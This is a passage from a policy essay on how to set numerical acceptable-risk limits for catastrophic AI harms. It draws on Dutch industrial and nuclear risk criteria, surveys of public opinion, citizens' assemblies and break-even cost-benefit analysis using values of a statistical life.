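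Dutch dykes would not meet the limit set for Dutch industry. Under that limit, which has a slope of -2, an accident that kills 2,000 people may happen no more than once in 4 billion years. If a dyke collapse killed 2,000 people and had a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, as the committee's figures imply, it would be 40,000 times too frequent. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, points out a related inconsistency. The industrial limit penalises large accidents, but the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences give every death the same weight. This weakens the argument from consistency, since anyone who wants AI to follow the Dutch example has to choose between the industrial approach and the one used for flood defences.

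### Revealed preference comes along with the number

Most of these limits start from a risk that people already bore. The aviation target was based on past accidents. The Dutch compared their individual limit with road deaths, and British safety regulators looked at activities such as driving. The American nuclear goal is explicitly a fraction of background risk, so it would have allowed a nuclear plant to be twice as dangerous if Americans had died in accidents twice as often. The goal is 0.1% of the background risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 1.8 million per year using Oi's figure of 56 accidental deaths per 100,000 Americans in 1975.

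So copying does not get rid of revealed preference. It moves it one step back, where it is harder to notice.

However, the accident statistics gave regulators only a baseline. They decided that a chemical plant could add 1% of the risk of driving, or a nuclear plant 0.1% of the background risk, and they could not have used data on behaviour to choose 1% over 10%. Those fractions were political decisions, some of which went through a parliament or a public consultation, and this gives the limits an authority that Starr's curves never had. But the people who made the Dutch decision were weighing the benefits of dykes and factories in the Netherlands, so copying their number to AI would set a limit without weighing the benefits of AI.

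Agreement among regulators is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many use 1 in a million per year for individual risk, but Koessler and colleagues suggest that they may have copied the number from one another. If ten agencies did this, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the first agency's opinion.

### One in a million for everyone at once

Suppose a government applied the Dutch limits to AI unchanged, despite these doubts. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, an extra yearly risk of 1 in a million per person means 8,200 expected deaths per year. As with the neighbours of a chemical plant, each person's risk would be the same if there were instead a 1 in a million chance each year that everyone died at once. The limit on individual risk would therefore permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction over a century.

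The limit on societal risk gives a very different answer. An F-N line needs a starting point and a slope, and the Dutch line allows an accident with 10*n* deaths a yearly probability of

> 10^-5 / *n*^2

For 8.2 billion deaths, *n* is 820 million and the limit is about 1.5 × 10^-23 per year, or one extinction every 7 × 10^22 years. That is about five trillion times the age of the universe.

Both limits belong to the same Dutch policy, and for extinction they differ by a factor of almost 10^17. Much of the strictness of the societal limit comes from the choice of slope:

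| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit at a slope of -2 | Yearly limit at a slope of -1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 25 million |
| 8.2 billion | 1.5 × 10^-23 | 2 × 10^-16 |

The choice makes a 40-fold difference for an accident that kills 1,000 people and a roughly 13-million-fold difference for extinction. Officials who were thinking about gas tanks had no reason to consider extinction.

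Neither limit was designed for this use. The individual limit protects people who live close to a hazardous site, and most people don't. By Ale's figures, the average Dutch resident's yearly risk of death from the chemical industry is about 6 in a billion, roughly 170 times below the limit, or about one death every ten years in a country of 16 million. Deaths can be very rare even under a limit that looks generous, because few people face a risk anywhere near it. In a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, everyone on Earth could be as exposed as the people who live next to a chemical plant.

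The societal limit assumes a local accident as well. The release of toxic gas at Bhopal in India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, killed some 3,000 people by Ale's count. Extinction would be almost three million times larger. The people who drew the limit as a straight line on a graph had no view about accidents of that size, even though the line can be extended to cover them. A developer also couldn't show that it met a limit of 10^-23, because the chance of a mistake in its calculation would be far greater than that.

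These problems are much less serious for smaller disasters. An AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people is within the range F-N lines were meant for, so a regulator could read off a limit without extending the line. The regulator would still have to choose between the Dutch line and other countries' very different ones.

### What a reliability engineer makes of AI

It may be possible to learn from other industries without settling on an exact limit. MIRI's essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) takes this approach. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The essay's author used to assess risks at the oil company ExxonMobil and speaks only for themselves.

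The author writes that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The author checks this against the average American's risk of dying in a car crash, which is about the same. NASA accepts a much higher risk, a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, but astronauts know the risk and decide that the work is worth it. When an accident could poison a nearby city, companies add several layers of protection and don't start an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence.

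The author then puts AI on the same scale. The worst credible outcome is human extinction, and the author takes its probability from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. A mature industry with an estimate like that would stop immediately, and its most senior experts would work on the problem until the number was far lower. The author guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000 at most, which is still above the limit of 3 in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere.

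The author concedes that the comparison is rough. The 5% covers the whole field over an unstated period, while industrial limits apply to one site for one year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI and the value of future lives.

Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk of extinction is an annual risk of 1 in 2,000 for each person alive, five times the level that the UK nuclear regulator calls unacceptable. But if ten companies each contribute a tenth of that risk, each company's share is 1 in 20,000. A British nuclear plant with that level of risk could keep running if its operator had made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). So industrial limits on individual risk don't by themselves support halting every AI company. Supporting that would also take a limit on the AI industry's total risk, or a stricter standard for an event that would kill everyone. Both seem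 reasonable, but the nuclear industry does not provide a number for either.

The other weak point is the 5% itself, which is an average of opinions and isn't based on a record of failures. The comparison won't persuade someone who thinks the true figure is 1 in a billion. But the argument that developers should have to show their systems are safe still holds. A refinery manager who said that nobody knew whether the plant would destroy the city would not get permission to open it. The author complains that no major AI company has published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards.

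### Data, sites and benefits

At the AI Action Summit, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these comparisons with AI developers and officials. According to the OECD's summary, in a section headed "Beware the analogy", participants objected that frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that it is hard to foresee what people will do with general-purpose systems. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

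The reply works well against the claim that a new technology can't have a limit at all, but it is less convincing about how to check whether a developer has met the limit. Engineers who assessed early reactors could estimate a plant's risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, parts that other industries had used for decades. AI researchers have no comparable set of components with known failure rates. They understand poorly why models fail, and a model may be replaced within months by one that behaves differently. Their estimates also have to cover more than accidental failures, because a terrorist who wants a model's help will look for ways around the safety system.

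An AI model has no fixed site, so its developer cannot use distance, one of the main tools of industrial safety. Dutch inspectors could make a filling station acceptable by keeping houses away from it, without changing the station. An AI developer can restrict who uses a model, but it cannot move the public out of range of a pandemic that the model helped cause.

The benefits are even harder to compare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, "the competing form of generating electricity". That comparison makes sense because both produce the same thing, so a country that refused one could use the other. AI has no single alternative. It competes with search engines in one use and with programmers in another, and in some areas of research it has no competitor.

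Shipping regulators tried to account for differences in benefit by copying a ratio instead of a limit. They calculated the benefit per death in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. They then applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may miss much of the benefit, such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue could also overstate the benefit, since a product can earn a great deal without doing society much good. Either way, the regulator would have to estimate AI's benefits directly rather than simply copy from another industry.

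Behrens and Özcan favour learning from other industries but concede that no other sector resembles AI in all its key features. They put more weight on how those industries organise safety. In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies must demonstrate that they meet it, and inspectors keep checking afterwards. AI companies still largely set and enforce their own standards.

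These arrangements are easier to transfer than the numbers, because they don't depend on flight hours or the distance to the nearest house. For example, an AI regulator could adapt the FAA's rule on single failures by forbidding any release in which one faulty filter would be enough to give a terrorist the help he needs, even before anyone agrees on how likely the filter is to fail.

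## Asking people what risk they would accept

Even a regulator with good inspectors and a rule against single failures has to decide how much remaining risk is too much. The people who would bear that risk have a strong claim to be heard, and asking them is the most direct way to learn their view.

### What a question can do that a purchase cannot

The AI user who would pay $61 a year to eliminate the risk of catastrophe cannot show this by cancelling her subscription, but she can tell an interviewer. People who have never used AI can also say what they would pay. Interviewers can ask what the government should allow as well, which people's purchases don't reveal.

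Starr's method needed decades of accident records, whereas a survey can cover a technology that has never had an accident or does not exist yet. A survey can also separate things that come together in real life, such as the wage, the danger and the lack of other work that a miner accepts as one package. A researcher can keep the danger the same, offer different benefits to different groups and see how the answers change. She can also tell people the size of the risk before asking whether they accept it, which avoids the problem of the driver who believes the risk is a tenth of its real size.

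### The League of Women Voters and 30 hazards

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, what risk they would accept. Doubts about Starr's many assumptions prompted the survey, according to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, in which three of the five (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) reviewed the research that followed.

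The study covered 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, and collected judgements of the benefits and present risks of each. Fischhoff and colleagues explained that a risk was "acceptable" if it was low enough that further safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it. This differed from the ideal risk, which would be zero. Participants could then call an activity's present risk acceptable, or say how many times safer the activity would have to be or how many times riskier it could be.

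Respondents judged most present risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance by trial and error. Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys kept finding similar judgments, and they conclude that people are dissatisfied with the balance that markets and regulators have struck.

The participants' estimates of present risks bore little relation to their estimates of benefits. But once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level that participants called acceptable, the more beneficial activities had the higher risks. So Starr was right that people will tolerate more risk for more benefit, although the pattern appeared in the risks people said they would accept rather than in the risks they live with, where he had looked for it.

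However, participants were told to consider the cost of safety, but not what that cost was, and none of them had to pay it. The finding is therefore evidence against assuming that people accept present risks, but weaker evidence of how much safety they would pay for.

The method also produces a multiple of the present risk, such as "ten times safer", but a threshold has to be a probability. Converting one to the other requires knowing the present risk. Accident records provide this for driving, but experts disagree about the present risk of AI catastrophes.

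### What Australians said about AI

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians in 2025 about numerical trade-offs involving AI. The results below come from *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), which summarises the answers without quoting the questions.

| Proposition | Response |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% agreed |
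| Delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in support |
| Delay it by 50 years | A majority in support |
| Accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half refused |

The second and fourth propositions are unusual because both involve giving something up for safety. Most people were willing to wait, but fewer were willing as the wait grew longer, which suggests that they gave some thought to what they would be giving up.

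### Is AI 4,000 times too risky?

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, compares the 94% with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, or 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. The article does not show the calculation, but readers can reconstruct it.

Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000. This matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, with about 330 people on each. In the article, the forecasters estimate a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100. Converting that risk into 600,000 deaths a year also requires knowing how many people a catastrophe would kill.

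The missing figures probably come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Its "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave a median probability of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI. The AI specialists' medians were 12% and 3%. Suppose that extinction kills 8.2 billion people, that any lesser catastrophe kills exactly 10% of them, and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years:

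| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Probability of a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 45 million | 320 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 607,000 | 4.3 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 | 4,000 | 28,000 |

Both of Noetel's multiples are about right if one accepts the inputs. But two-thirds of the expected deaths in the first column come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. If AI could cause a catastrophe but not extinction, the multiple would fall to about 1,550.

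The comparison also depends on counting deaths per year across the whole world. Noetel also puts the risk of death per flight at 1 in 30 million. If a billion people use AI and each day of use counts as one flight, the superforecasters' estimate is one death per 600,000 flights, which is only 50 times worse than flying. The yearly total is the better measure for a disaster that would also kill people who never use AI, but nobody knows which measure the respondents had in mind when they said AI should be as safe as a plane.

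Noetel overreaches in describing this as the risk that Australians "currently face", because the forecasts cover everything AI might do by 2100, including AI far more capable than today's. The image of daily crashes is also misleading, because the superforecasters' figures imply about a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens. But the basic conclusion would hold even if the superforecasters had overestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, since AI would still be expected to kill four times as many people as aviation.

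### One survey, very different limits

It is harder to turn the answers into a threshold. If "as safe as aviation" means no more than 150 expected deaths per year worldwide, then the permitted probability depends on the size of the event:

| Deaths in one event | Yearly probability that gives 150 expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15%, or about once every seven years |
| 820 million | 1 in 5.5 million |
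| 8.2 billion | 1 in 55 million |

The last two limits are strict, but the first is 15,000 times looser than the invented threshold of 1 in 100,000 for a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It would allow an AI-assisted attack of that size about every seven years, and it's hard to believe that 94% of Australians would accept that.

The question about climate change and longer lives implies a different limit. If half of the respondents refused a 1% risk and the other half would have taken it, the median respondent's limit is about 1%, at least when the rewards are that large. A company that promised such rewards could cite the survey as public consent to a 1% chance of catastrophe. The aviation standard is some 700 times stricter and would allow about a 1 in 73,000 chance of losing a tenth of humanity over 75 years.

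If every respondent saw both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation's level of safety but did not refuse the 1% risk. Their answers may have been consistent, since one question offered enormous benefits and the other apparently offered none. The League members had also allowed more risk for more benefit. But a regulator could use the same survey to defend either limit.

When asked about delay, four in five people preferred a 0.5% risk after ten years to a 5% risk now. They might have found 0.5% unacceptable too, so their answers do not establish what risk they would accept.

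### Polls that leave out the number

Most polls on AI do not ask about a level of risk. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, in which 65% of Australians said that the potential risks of AI outweigh its potential benefits. This result does not show how much safer AI would have to be to reverse that judgement. Even on this simple question, results vary between polls. The Lowy Institute's figure in March 2026 was 64%, while the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published in February, put it at 46%. Different answer options, such as one for calling risks and benefits equal, could explain much of the gap.

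The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% of them want an immediate pause until the technology is "proven to be safe". Taken literally, that is a risk limit of zero, which no developer could ever show it had met. Some of the 64% would presumably accept a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, and others 1 in 1,000, but both groups would give the same answer to the question.

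Researchers could get closer to a numerical threshold by having people choose between options. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which respondents chose between two proposals for regulation. A proposal might aim to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, and might apply nationally or internationally. Researchers could replace these aims with specific probabilities of catastrophe and specific benefits. After enough choices, they could estimate how much extra risk people would accept for a given benefit, without asking anyone to name a limit.

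### Five per cent or one in 15 million

All such questions depend on how well people understand small probabilities, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) cites an earlier survey by the same institute, which asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

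The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the result does not show which mattered more. Plausibly, people who think something is very unlikely write down a percentage that feels low, such as 1% or 5%, but 1 in 20 looks enormous beside the odds of a lightning strike. Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, replied to Bouchard that this is a problem with measuring low probabilities rather than with the phrasing of questions in general. That may be right, but the problem would still apply to risk thresholds for AI, because they are low probabilities.

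The survey asked what risk people expected, not what they would accept, but both answers use the same scale. Someone who means "hardly any risk at all" but has to give a percentage may well write 1%, which is 1,000 times the invented threshold of 1 in 100,000. The League of Women Voters method has the same problem. A person who wants the risk of extinction to be 100 times lower would set her limit at 1 in 2,000 if she starts from an estimate of 5%, but at 1 in 1.5 billion if she starts from 1 in 15 million.

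SARA's aviation question avoids this problem by using a familiar comparison instead of a number. But whoever writes the question chooses the comparison. Most people might also agree that AI should be at least as safe as driving. At the American road risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the limit would then be about 5,500 times looser than aviation's 1 in 55 million.

The public can still reason about risk. Slovic and colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths from various hazards come fairly close to the technical figures. Their judgements of "risk" differ from the experts' mainly because they also consider factors such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. (Whether those factors justify stricter limits is a separate dispute.) Survey questions about "risk" therefore measure something different from questions about deaths.

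Researchers can at least test whether the numbers affected people's answers. SARA's delay would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Researchers could ask a second group about the same delay for a cut from 0.005% to 0.0005%, which is also tenfold but prevents a thousandth as much expected harm. If 80% of that group were also in favour, people would be responding to the words "ten times safer", and their answers would not help anyone choose between a risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 100,000.

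### Cheap answers and refused bargains

Economists distrust surveys because respondents face no consequences for their answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll that gives this view some support. Of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many of the 27% may not have meant "likely", or they may have thought voting would make no difference. Either way, one can't assume they would still support a strict limit once it raised prices or delayed a medicine.

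SARA's climate question produced the opposite puzzle, because half the respondents turned down an offer that looks very good for them. Take a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, and suppose the catastrophe would kill her immediately. If she accepts, she has a 99% chance of living another 60 years, or 59.4 years on average. If she cared only about how long she lives, she should accept any risk of catastrophe up to one in three.

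There are still sensible reasons to refuse. She may care more about her children, or about humanity's future, than about 20 extra years. She may think it wrong to gamble with the lives of people who have not agreed to it. Or she may not believe that AI would solve climate change, in which case she has answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. A calculation could in principle account for the first reason by placing a higher value on what would be lost. The second is an objection to trading lives for benefits at all, so changing the numbers would not resolve it.

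Refusal may also reflect distrust of the people making the offer. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. If a respondent would accept a 1% risk from a public laboratory but not from a company, the survey has measured her opinion of companies as well as her tolerance for risk. Harry Otway, an earlier critic of Starr's curves, made a broader version of this complaint with a colleague in 1982. According to Slovic and colleagues, the two argued that research on risk perception was serving a debate that was really about whether institutions were legitimate and whether hazards and benefits were fairly distributed.

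Some people do not see a trade-off between risk and benefit. Another study in the review by Slovic and colleagues grouped participants by how they judged a set of hazards. One group saw the highly beneficial activities as low in risk and the risky ones as low in benefit. People who think this way about AI would find it hard to say how much risk they would accept for its benefits, because they believe it is either risky or beneficial, but not both.

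### Giving people time to think

The main reply to these objections is that they apply to quick questionnaires, which give most respondents a few minutes to consider something they may never have thought about. In a deliberative poll, ordinary people study balanced material, question experts and discuss the subject as a group, and researchers compare their opinions before and after. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and ends with recommendations.

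Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are especially well suited to deciding how much risk a society is prepared to bear, because that question is about values and there is time to think it over. Investigating why an AI system failed is a poor task for an assembly because it requires specialists and speed, and the details may be dangerous to share. Xiyue would also have assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits.

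Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which started with a long-term emissions target and turned it into specific policies. It shows that citizens can work out how to meet a target, which is easier than choosing one.

The assemblies on AI so far have not chosen an acceptable level of risk either. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who met for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals. A survey of 734 residents beforehand found that 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly called for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, labels for work made by humans and limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. It grouped its proposals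 under five issues (the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices), which did not include how much catastrophic risk to accept.

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an earlier exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project, came closer to the subject. It found that participants wanted regulation and rejected a "Wild West", but cared more about good governance than about specific risks. This suggests that an assembly asked for a numerical risk threshold might spend much of its time discussing who would enforce it.

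In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Its control groups make it possible to separate the effect of the discussion from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. The lab has also run a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Its *People Shaping AI* describes this forum as the first to span the industry.

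There is good evidence that ordinary people will give up several days to discuss AI and can produce detailed proposals, but these exercises do not show that deliberation overcomes people's difficulty with small probabilities. Organisers could test this fairly easily by convening two assemblies on the same question and giving one percentages and the other odds. Both would hear from experts who think catastrophe is likely and others who think it is next to impossible, and both would learn what would be lost through a delay. Similar limits would be a strong reason to take the number seriously, while limits thousands of times apart would mean that four days of discussion had not removed the effect of the format.

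### Whose answers, and how well informed

A threshold for AI has to cover the whole world, but SARA surveyed only Australians, and the 1978 survey covered only members of one American civic group. A larger sample from more countries would help, but it would also reveal disagreements that an average hides. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Young people would have to live with the limit for longer, and one based on their views would probably be stricter.

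People who volunteer to talk about AI also give different estimates of its risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI at about 50%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

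The Swiss organisers tried to correct for this. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom about 10% filled in the questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers weighted the final draw by age, sex, education and politics, which lowered the share with degrees from 49% to 38%. Weighting could not correct for the absence of the 90% who never replied. The organisers suspect that some of them felt they did not know enough about AI.

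The Future of Life Institute found that Americans' knowledge of AI is broad but not deep, so many people who answer an ordinary survey have only a rough idea of what they are accepting. An assembly can teach its members, but after four days with experts they no longer think like the public they represent, and the rest of the public may see no reason to accept a risk threshold set by 40 strangers. The organisers also choose the experts and the reading, which gives them some of the same influence over the result that survey writers have.

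Opinion also changes over time. The share of Australians who told the Lowy Institute that AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% in November 2026. If a regulator had set a limit by survey in 2024, it would have to decide whether to ask again, and a company halfway through training a model would want to know which year's answer applied. Surveys also can't settle whether a public body has the authority to impose the answer on people who disagreed with it.

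## Calculating the limit from costs and benefits

The Australian survey's question about delaying AI asked people to choose between two courses of action, whereas most questions about acceptable risk describe a danger and ask how much of it people would tolerate. Supporters of formal decision analysis think comparing options is the right approach, and that it should be done by listing the possible consequences of each option and adding them up.

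### Options instead of risks

Fischhoff (1994), the psychologist who led the 1978 survey of League members, points out in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose courses of action that carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take a larger risk to pass a slow car, or a smaller one by delaying the trip home until well after the bars have closed. How much risk she accepts depends on what she would gain and what else she could do. Fischhoff suggests that it might be best to avoid the term "acceptable level of risk".

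The other attraction of this method is that it opens value judgments to scrutiny. An executive who declares a model safe enough has implicitly decided how much a death matters compared with a late release, but nobody else can see that decision. A decision analyst has to write down a figure for it, and anyone who disagrees can change the figure and see whether the resulting limit changes.

The method has six steps:

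1. List the options, such as releasing a model now, releasing it later, restricting who can use it, or never releasing it.
2. List the good and bad outcomes that each option could lead to.
3. Estimate the probability of each outcome.
4. Give each outcome a value in a common unit, usually money.
5. Multiply each value by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.
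6. Change the doubtful figures one at a time to see whether a different option comes out on top.

In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) illustrates the valuation with a proposal to coat fresh vegetables in a waxy chemical that keeps them from spoiling but can cause cancer. The analyst converts the reduced spoilage, the labour and materials, and the workers' cancer risk into dollars, then adds them up. Shrader-Frechette knows of no economist or policymaker who thinks this total should be the only basis for a decision.

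### The break-even probability

When there are only two options, these steps reduce to a short formula. Suppose a company can release a model now or after six months of safety work. Releasing now brings an extra benefit *B*, because people get to use the model sooner. It also brings an extra probability *p* of a disaster that would cause a loss *L*. The expected advantage of releasing now is

> *B* − *pL*

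This is positive only if *p* is smaller than *B*/*L*, so the break-even probability is

> *p\** = *B*/*L*

An attack that killed 10,000 people would cause a loss of $130 billion if each death is valued at $13 million, which is close to the figure US agencies use. If releasing now instead of in six months is worth $1.3 billion, *p\** is 1%. The company should wait if waiting would cut the probability of the attack by more than one percentage point, and release now if waiting would cut it by less.

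Only the difference in risk between releasing immediately and waiting matters. If the probability of an attack is 3% with an immediate release and 1.5% after the safety work, *p* is 1.5 percentage points, and the company should wait.

Unlike the limits in other industries, *p\** changes from one release to the next, because each has its own *B*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to fix a limit in advance, since a company with a finished model could always find a few more benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators should weigh the benefits when they define a threshold, without letting companies bring them up again when applying it. A regulator could therefore calculate *p\** for a typical release and hold every company to the result.

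### The choice of alternative

Suppose the same company instead sets *B* at $130 billion, the model's value to society over its lifetime. Then *p\** is 100%, so any probability of the attack is acceptable, and a release that was certain to kill 10,000 people would still break even.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares releasing the model now with never releasing it. That comparison is relevant only if the company has no other choice. With a third option in the table, the answer changes. These figures are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars:

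| Option | Benefit | Probability of attack | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 130 | 5% | 6.5 | 123.5 |
| Release after six months | 128.7 | 1% | 1.3 | 127.4 |

Releasing immediately is far better than not releasing at all, but $3.9 billion worse than waiting. A company that left out the last row could report a very large net benefit and still have made the wrong choice.

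Similarly, a company that counts only its model's marginal risk over competitors' models already on the market has to count only the marginal benefit too. If a competitor's model already provides 99% of the $130 billion benefit, the new model adds $1.3 billion and the limit is 1% again. Combining marginal risk with total benefit would make almost any release look worthwhile.

The benefit can also consist of lives. If getting the model six months earlier would save 100 people through better medicine, *B* is already $1.3 billion at $13 million per life. The value of a life then cancels out, because *p\** is the 100 lives saved divided by the 10,000 at risk. This is developers' best argument against long delays, but they would need to show that the model would save those lives, and save them sooner.

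Break-even limits can be far looser than the limits in other industries. For an attack that kills 1,000 people, *L* falls to $13 billion, and a $1.3 billion benefit justifies a 10% probability. The invented threshold of 1 in 100,000 is 10,000 times stricter, and the Dutch nuclear limit for the same number of deaths is 100 million times stricter. A regulator who used the 1 in 100,000 threshold would have to reject a release worth an extra $1 million with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing the attack, even though the expected loss would be only $260,000. So anyone who wants limits as strict as those for nuclear plants needs a reason beyond expected deaths, such as catastrophe aversion or distrust of the probabilities.

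### What a statistical life costs

The $13 million is a value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death and is not, as many people think, the price of a particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce her yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each pay that much, they spend $10 million in total and, on average, one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

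The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Its latest values took effect in March 2026. Using $14.2 million lowers the limit in the example from 1% to 0.92%.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings, which would put almost no value on the life of a retired person. They later used the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. In *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) call this extra pay the most enduring measure of how individuals make decisions about their own health and safety.

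The calculation therefore still uses revealed preferences as an input. The US figure comes from 15 studies of wages and fatal accidents that the US Department of Transportation identified for its 2013 guidance. The department excluded six and averaged the other nine, which gave $9.1 million in 2012. Officials have since adjusted that average only for prices and incomes. The department excluded two of the six studies because their estimates, about $22 million and $36 million, were "implausibly high". Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million, or 39% higher. The exclusions may have been right, since one of the researchers admitted that his own estimates were very high. But to call an estimate implausible, officials must already have had some idea of what was plausible.

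The objections to Starr's use of miners' wages also apply here. Surveys could replace the wage data, but the Department notes that survey answers have not consistently risen in proportion to the size of the risk. The same weakness could undermine surveys about AI.

The Department also assumes that people's willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, and acknowledges that this fails for large risks. At $14.2 million per life, avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth $1,420, which many people could pay in a year. Avoiding a 1 in 10 risk would be worth $1.42 million, which very few could pay. The assumption is reasonable for the attack in the example because a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, spread over the world's population, adds only about 1 in 80 million to each person's risk. It would fail for a disaster that gave everyone a substantial chance of dying, and extinction raises further difficulties.

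Still, the value of a life usually matters less than the other inputs. Shipping regulators, for example, have used a much lower figure. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, give it as $3 million and calculate that it should be about $7 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | *B* ($ billion) | *L* ($ billion) | Limit *p\** |
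|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.3 | 130 | 1% |
| Each death valued at $14.2 million | 1.3 | 142 | 0.92% |
| Each death valued at $3 million | 1.3 | 30 | 4.3% |
| Attack also does $500 billion of economic damage | 1.3 | 630 | 0.2% |
| Attack kills 100,000 people | 1.3 | 1,300 | 0.1% |
| Comparison with never releasing | 130 | 130 | 100% |

The highest value of a life in the table is almost five times the lowest, and the limit changes by the same factor. The choice of alternative changes the limit by a factor of 100.

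*L* is also hard to estimate for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes asking insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the US government has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Their estimates would probably be too low to use as *L* directly, because insurers would count only their own payouts, and many victims of a worldwide disaster would have no insurance. But the estimates would at least come from companies that are used to pricing rare events.

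### How shipping regulators do it

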